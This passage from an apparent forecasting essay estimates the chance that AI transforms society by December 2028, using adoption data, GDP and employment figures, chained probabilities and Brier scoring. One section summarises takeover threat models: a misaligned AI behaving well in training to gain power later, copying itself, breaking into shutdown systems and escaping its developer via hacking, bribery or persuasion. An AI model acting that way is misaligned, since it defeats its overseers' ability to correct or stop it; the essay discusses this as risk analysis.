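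But even this is a decade, and it begins only when AI matches human researchers. They accept that the extra research may take a few more years to produce new technology. By their numbers, most of the progress also comes late in the decade. At the start, AI contributes as much research effort as all human researchers, which doubles the total. After a year of fivefold growth in AI's contribution, the total is six times what it was before AI. In their model, the pace of progress rises with the 0.75 power of effort, so over that year it goes from 1.7 to 3.8 times the old pace. The first year would therefore bring about two and a half years of ordinary progress, or between four and five years with 25-fold growth.

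Physical production also starts slowly. New power stations and high-tech factories usually take one to three years to build, although Tesla built a factory in Shanghai in ten months. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse put production of humanoid robots at perhaps 10,000 a year. If manufacturers now make ten times as many and double their rate every six months, they would have made about a million robots by December 2028. If each robot did the work of five people, together they would do the work of about five million people, compared with a global workforce of more than three billion.

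The AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey also estimated this delay. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), they gave a median 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of human-level AI, and 80% within 30 years. The two-year figure was also 20% in 2016 and 2022, so Alexander's doubts about such answers may apply here too. Still, most respondents did not expect explosive progress within two years, even after human-level AI.

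### Changes that would not wait for adoption

Slow tasks limit how much AI can speed up an economy, because an economy has to do all its tasks. This limit is much less reassuring when someone is trying to seize power, because they can choose the few tasks that matter and ignore the rest.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how AI might take control. A system whose goals conflict with people's interests could behave well in training because it expects to gain power later. By the time anyone noticed, it might have copied itself many times and broken into the systems meant to shut it down. A small group that controlled a superintelligent AI might also use it to seize power, and others might use AI to design a disease that spreads faster than any natural one. None of these requires offices or factories to have adopted AI. Kokotajlo has argued that one very capable system might be enough to bring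 about the point of no return.

These routes have their own obstacles. Governments have armies, police and their own AI, and an attacker would need people or machines to act in the physical world. An AI that relied on hacking, bribery or persuasion could move faster than one that had to wait for factories to build a robot army, because it could use people and equipment that already exist.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a loss of control, because they think people can keep AI as a tool without drastic new laws. Their argument about slow adoption only partly supports this view. AI that doesn't run power grids or weapons has fewer ways to do harm, but AI companies use their newest models heavily before releasing them, so a dangerous system could escape from its developer while most businesses were still deciding whether to buy an older version.

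A sudden change of this kind needs its own probability, which depends mainly on how soon such a system could exist and how well its developers can control it. The slow spread of AI through ordinary businesses is not a reason to lower that probability.

### Adoption, output and jobs in late 2026

Surveys of AI use can give very different impressions. Stanford's AI Index found that 88% of organisations used AI in 2025, according to International Business Times' *AI's Next Infrastructure Question* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by Carollo, Crane and other economists at the US Federal Reserve, found that most firms were using AI little or not at all, although adoption was growing rapidly. Both findings can be true, because an organisation may count as a user when a single department has tried AI, and large organisations are more likely than small firms to have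 tried it.

The effect on output is still small. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how much building data centres has added to US GDP. Companies are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and their equipment, but this has raised GDP by only about 0.3% because most of the equipment is imported. The stock market boom that came with it brings the total to about 0.6%. If the spending keeps growing by half a percent of GDP a year, construction alone will have raised GDP by about 0.7% by the end of 2028. That is far below the 15% in the growth test, so meeting the test depends almost entirely on what people do with AI once the data centres are running.

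Furman leaves the benefits of using AI out of these estimates because he finds the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". An AI expert at Stanford was more optimistic in February, saying that American productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that a "harvest phase" had begun (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). On this view, productivity follows a J-shaped curve, in which companies first spend time and money reorganising and see the gains later. Carollo and colleagues think most of the recent improvement began too early for today's AI to have caused it.

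Neither view implies growth of 15% a year. American output per hour has grown by an average of 1.6% a year since 2007, according to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025). Doubling that rate would be very good for the economy, but it would not make much difference to the answer in December 2028.

Call centres offer an early look at AI's effect on jobs, because chatbots are good at answering customers' questions. In October 2026, *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, found that the number of call-centre workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The number had fallen year over year for eight quarters in a row, most steeply in the latest quarter. Before ChatGPT, call-centre jobs in middle-income countries had grown in line with other office jobs, which are still growing. This makes AI a likely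 cause, though the timing alone can't prove it.

The decline began in rich countries and has not reached everyone. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still expanding, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). In the United States, Carollo and colleagues found some effect on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations, but only small and mixed effects on the overall labour market.

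The employment test requires a far larger change. About 80% of Americans aged 25 to 54 have jobs, so a fall of ten percentage points within two years would mean that one in eight of those workers had lost their jobs. Call centres, among the workplaces most exposed to AI, have lost about one job in nineteen in nearly three years.

These figures are evidence against a transformation that has already started, but only weak evidence against one that starts in 2027, because the AI that would cause it does not exist yet. In the *AI 2027* scenario, ordinary life changes little until AI takes over AI research.

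Slow adoption could still delay that AI. Van Nieuwerburgh expects five of the largest technology companies to invest more than $800 billion in 2026. That would be the first year they invest more than their operations bring in. They increasingly depend on lenders and outside investors, who may not wait many years for customers to pay. If the money ran short, the companies would have fewer chips for both research and customers.

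### The figures that would move first

In the fast case, companies would use AI much more heavily before they produced much more with it. They would probably stop hiring before they laid off large numbers of people. The thresholds in the table are rough judgements, except those in the last two rows, which follow from the December 2028 question.

| Figure, in the order it would probably move | Late 2026 | Sign of the fast case |
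|---|---|---|
| Firms' use of AI | Most use it little or not at all | Most use it for their main work by the end of 2027 |
| Hiring of young office workers | Some effect | Steep falls in many occupations, without a recession |
| Call-centre jobs worldwide | 5.3% below their peak | Falls of more than 10% a year, including in the Philippines |
| US output per hour | Average growth of 1.6% a year since 2007 | More than 5% a year for several quarters |
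| US employment, ages 25 to 54 | About 80% | Average falls of 0.4 percentage points a month |
| US GDP per person | Ordinary growth | Average growth of 3.6% a quarter for a year |

Industrial robots and new power stations are also worth watching, because physical work would eventually limit growth that came from office work alone. Long-term interest rates could move before any of these figures do, but they are harder to interpret.

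The growth test will become hard to pass well before December 2028. The last four quarters that count run from October 2027 to September 2028, so the 15% rise must begin by the autumn of 2027. By the end of April 2028, the government will have published figures for the first two of those quarters. If growth was ordinary in both, GDP per person would have to rise by nearly 7% in each of the other two, more than it usually rises in three years.

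## Combine the findings into a probability and keep score

Most two-year claims need three things to happen in order. First, a company builds a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Second, the SAR leads to AI that is better than top experts at virtually every cognitive task (TED-AI) before the two years are up. Third, society changes in the time that remains. A reader can estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiply the three numbers.

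| Set of inputs | SAR by December 2028 | TED-AI follows in time | Society then changes in time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 9% |
| Bold | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 32% |

Society counts as transformed here if most people would notice the difference in their own work or safety, even if official statistics did not show it yet.

### Where the inputs come from

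The first input has the most support from published forecasts. Lifland and colleagues think an SAR is likely in 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028.

Dates from company leaders need to be moved somewhat later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated progress, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is 15 months away. If it also takes one to three times as long as expected, it will be met between March 2028 and September 2030, and only the first nine months of that range fall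 inside the two-year window.

For the second input, the AI Futures Project gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. If "likely" means about 70% for an SAR in 2027, the group expects TED-AI to follow by the end of that year in roughly half to nine-tenths of the cases where an SAR arrives. But a modest delay would make a large difference. In *AI 2027*, the step from automated programming to superintelligence takes up most of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in February 2026 that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this step would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, ending after the window closes.

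The third input is mostly judgement. The nearest published figure is the 20% chance that AI researchers gave in 2023 to explosive technological progress within two years of human-level AI, but under this deadline society would usually have less than one year. Alexander gives a reason for a higher estimate in Astral Codex Ten. He argues that in many fields AI went from below a child's level to an expert's in a few years, and that it has less far to go from there to surpass the greatest genius. He therefore expects superhuman AI to arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading. If so, the slow adoption of today's AI is a poor guide to what stronger AI would do.

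Multiplying the first two inputs gives the chance of TED-AI by December 2028, which is 12%, 36% or 64% in the three sets. Patel reports Erdil's and Kokotajlo's estimates for a similar event, an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gives it about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. If both accepted 0.25 for the last step, Erdil's chance of a changed society would be 5% and Kokotajlo's at least 12%, so they would disagree much less about society than about AI.

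Most of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Someone who sees a 20% chance of a slowdown large enough to prevent the change should lower the middle result from 9% to about 7%.

### The step that matters most

The next table starts from the middle set and changes one input at a time to its cautious or bold value.

| Input changed | Result with the cautious value | Result with the bold value |
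|---|---|---|
| SAR by December 2028 | 4.5% | 12% |
| TED-AI follows in time | 6% | 12% |
| Society then changes in time | 3.6% | 18% |

Hardly anyone has studied the last step, so it has the widest range and changes the answer most. Most of the argument in November 2026 was about the first step. Someone who wants a better estimate would probably learn more from studying how quickly organisations could use TED-AI than from calculating again when an SAR will arrive.

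Comparing the result with the starting probability of about 3% is a useful check. To move from 3% to 9%, a reader needs evidence that is about three times as likely to appear if the change is coming as if it isn't. To reach 32%, the evidence must be about 15 times as likely. Rapid progress in mathematics and a faster pace of research at one company could reasonably justify 9%, but 32% is hard to defend while so little of the evidence concerns society.

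The December 2028 question should get a lower probability because it requires a very large change in American growth or employment figures by the autumn of 2028. TED-AI would probably have to exist by the end of 2027. Suppose the chance of that is 25%, and the chance that the figures then change enough in time is 5%. The product is a little over 1%, or about 2% after allowing for other causes.

### A detailed story and a long list of doubts

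People often find a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same diplomatic break. The combination cannot be more likely than the break alone, but the forecasters' typical estimate for it was more than three times as high (0.47% against 0.14%), because the invasion gave them a reason to expect the break.

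A good AI scenario has the same effect. Each extra detail, such as a stolen model or a secret project, makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. Writing down the steps helps, because the whole story can't be more likely than its least likely step. Even the bold inputs don't justify a probability above 50%.

Multiplying can also produce a number that is much too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. An even chance at each stage gave Trump about 2% overall, but he won the nomination the following summer. One surprise doesn't prove the estimate was wrong, but the chance should have risen from stage to stage, because a candidate who survives the first few is probably stronger than people thought.

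The steps towards a transformed society are linked in the same way. Davidson points out that METR's study is a reason to expect automated AI research sooner and also makes an intelligence explosion afterwards more likely, though many people consider only the first effect. He says the study changed his views strongly on the first and moderately on the second.

A simple example shows how much such links can matter. Suppose a reader thinks these two worlds are equally likely:

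- **AI progress is easy.** An SAR has a 90% chance, TED-AI then has a 90% chance, and social change then has a 40% chance. The product is 32%.
- **AI progress is hard.** The chances are 30%, 30% and 10%, and the product is about 1%.

The average of the two products is 17%, but multiplying the averages of the separate inputs (0.6, 0.6 and 0.25) gives only 9%. The lower figure leaves out what the earlier steps would teach the reader about the later ones. If an SAR arrives, the reader is probably in the easy world, and the chance of TED-AI should rise from 60% to 75%. If TED-AI arrives as well, the chance of social change should rise from 25% to 37%. A reader can avoid this error by imagining that it is 2028 and an SAR already exists, and then asking what is likely to happen next.

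A chain also leaves out routes that skip some of its steps. AI weaker than TED-AI might help someone start a pandemic, or replace enough office workers to cause a political crisis. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the debate about AI safety should centre on an intelligence explosion. If all the other routes together have a 2% chance, the middle estimate rises from 9% to about 11%.

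A claim about a point of no return needs a different last step, because reaching that point doesn't depend on businesses adopting AI. In Patel's interview, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three, and the chance of AI taking power in that time at nearer 10% than 1%. If only superintelligence could take power, dividing the second estimate by the first gives a rough figure for the last step. If superintelligence arrives within the year, the chance that it also takes power in that year is nearer 30% than 3%.

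### How to revise the number

Suppose a reader begins at 9% and is waiting for a sign that has a 60% chance of appearing if society is about to be transformed and a 30% chance if it isn't. If the sign appears, the probability rises to about 16%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 5%.

The sign will probably not appear, so the reader can expect the next revision to be downwards. But a rise, though less likely, would be about twice as large as the fall, and the two balance exactly when weighted by their probabilities. Strictly speaking, then, the rule that nobody should be able to predict the direction of a forecaster's next revision is about the average revision. For any deadline, a quiet month should usually lower the probability a little, and important news should occasionally raise it a lot.

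The AI Futures Project seems to understand the rule. Its April 2026 update was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Given the reactions to METR's study in November, it is less clear whether the wider AI community follows the rule.

Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric" and mentions people who posted that the results had made them feel physically ill. He at first largely confirmed METR's findings, but moved part of the way back after more thought and new evidence. He thinks others have been too quick to move in one direction. People who update this way will respond strongly to each alarming result and hardly at all to OpenAI's lower figures.

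Mowshowitz had made a different complaint four days earlier. He thinks many people were late to change their minds, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast their research was moving earlier in the year. "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago," he wrote. He also worries that some are now overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

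Both complaints may be fair. People can ignore many small pieces of evidence, then change their estimates too much when a well-known organisation publishes a large one. Anyone can check their habits by listing their last ten changes of mind about AI. If nearly all of them went in the same direction, the person was probably adjusting too slowly or noticing only one kind of news.

It is also easy to count the same cause twice. On 24 November METR published an analysis of OpenAI's data on how well its models predict text, which showed a jump in about March 2026. The jump could be further evidence that AI is speeding up research, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up the first stage of training, and it may have fixed that problem and caught up. Its president, Greg Brockman, described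 the model released around that time as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, only that any other explanation should have to account for the data better. If the jump is just as likely under the ordinary explanation as it is if AI is speeding up research, it should hardly change anyone's date.

### Dates to check in 2027 and 2028

The most useful signs are those the two sides disagree about beforehand. Erdil made two easily checked predictions for 2027. He expects AI that can beat any video game on the online shop Steam, and AI that can control robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If both come true, that is little evidence for Kokotajlo's side, because Erdil expects them even though, as Patel reports, his median date for the full automation of work is 2040. If both fail, progress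 is slower than even a sceptic expected.

| Date | What to check | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| End of February 2027 | Has any company built an SAR? | The AI Futures Project's full model gives this an even chance, so a "no" is mild evidence against the model |
| Start of July 2027 | Does Anthropic have the "powerful AI" it forecast? | Redwood Research's criteria settle this, and a "no" counts against the company's forecast |
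| End of 2027 | Has any company built an SAR? | A "no" is stronger evidence against the group, since all its members called this likely |
| March 2028 | Does OpenAI have its automated AI researcher? | Look for research that people no longer direct, because the company chose the name and can stretch it |
| End of April 2028 | Did US growth surge around the turn of the year? | Without a surge, the growth test is almost out of reach |
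| December 2028 | What is the answer to the December 2028 question? | Score it |

Outsiders may not know at once whether a company has an SAR, so METR's regular measurements are worth following between these dates. The doubling time is a better guide than the latest time horizon. When ErnestScribbler accounted for people's failed attempts at the tasks, the estimates of AI's time horizons rose by 28–47%, but the doubling time hardly changed. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure, so a missing result doesn't necessarily mean progress has slowed.

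Progress on judgement would be more informative than another high score in programming. Newsroom America reports that in METR's latest tests, AI did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and failed to design useful tests. A sudden improvement on both would suggest that skills AI learns from checkable tasks carry over to other work. But if the gap Naam found between benchmark forecasts and real work inside OpenAI keeps growing through 2027, the early dates will be much harder to believe.

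### Scoring a forecast

A forecast counts only if someone records it before the answer is known. The sceptical essay *My AI Predictions for 2027* acknowledges this. Its author had imagined gloating at Christmas 2027, but realised that this wouldn't count without a public prediction. The essay predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". Recording these predictions was better than keeping them private, but people could argue for years about what "scary" and "meaningfully" mean.

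A better record includes the date, a question with settled terms, a probability and the main reason for it:

> As of December 2026, I give a 2% chance that the answer to the December 2028 question is yes. TED-AI may arrive in time, but output and employment are unlikely to change that fast. I will review this estimate after the April 2028 growth figures.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple way to score such forecasts in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is:

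> (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table gives the scores of three people who answer the December 2028 question differently. Its last column shows each person's expected score if the true chance were 9%.

| Forecast | Score if no | Score if yes | Average if the true chance is 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
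| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.96 | 0.087 |
| 9% | 0.008 | 0.83 | 0.082 |
| 32% | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.135 |

Forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they actually believe, without exaggerating or hiding doubts. The rule also penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad received a penalty of 0.95, while the experts' 8.6% forecast received 0.84.

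One question can't show whether 2% or 9% was the better estimate. If the answer is no, the 2% forecast scores better by less than 0.01. A reader who puts a probability on every row of the table of dates will have several scores by the end of 2028, and a much better idea of whether they expect AI to advance too quickly or too slowly. Todd checked the forecasts he had made in March 2025 and found that his numbers were too low, although many people had accused him of believing company hype.

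### Acting on a small probability

A small probability can still justify action. Preparation is worth its cost when:

> probability × loss that preparation would prevent > cost of preparation

If a precaution would prevent a loss 50 times as large as its cost, it is worth taking at any probability above 2%. A hospital can easily justify practising without its computers, since the practice would also help after an ordinary power cut. The case for leaving a four-year degree because the world might change by 2028 is weaker. With a 9% chance of transformation, the degree would still be useful in most futures, and it isn't clear that leaving would help in the others.

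Mistakes in either direction are more serious for governments. If they ignore a correct warning and AI takes power, they may have no second chance. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current method has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. But acting on a false alarm could also do lasting harm, by delaying useful medicines or giving a few officials emergency powers over an important technology. As with Ehrlich's proposals on famine, measures that are harder to reverse should require stronger evidence.

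A failed warning may also make people less willing to listen to the next one. The best evidence comes from weather forecasting. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms, probably because people had stopped taking shelter. An increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much areas differ, was associated with 12–29% more deaths. But when Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States in 2019, they found that people's beliefs about false alarms did not match the real rate in their county. They concluded that fears of complacency might be overblown.

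A 2015 experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn suggests how to limit the damage. Volunteers decided each day whether to treat a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer. They were less likely to follow the advice after many false alarms, and slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not help much. Telling them the probability of frost made them more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions. Tornadoes and frost are familiar and frequent, so people may react differently to a single warning about AI. Still, if AI has not transformed society by January 2029, a forecaster who publicly said "about one in ten" will have much less to explain than one who said "two years left".

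Since nobody knows the date, some advisers recommend spending money now to keep options open. Clark, in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND paper that recommends this strategy, called "Freedom of Action", for the United States because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which problems people could leave until superintelligent AI can help with them. Problems can't wait if they arise before that help exists, or if the chance to act on them will disappear early.

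Mowshowitz's test is that a plan should work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. Better protection against the theft of AI models passes, because the models will be worth stealing in 2035 too. A legal power to stop a dangerous training run also passes, if it has clear conditions and expires unless lawmakers renew it. A plan to spend all of a safety organisation's money by the end of 2028 fails, because the organisation would no longer exist if the transformation came in 2031.
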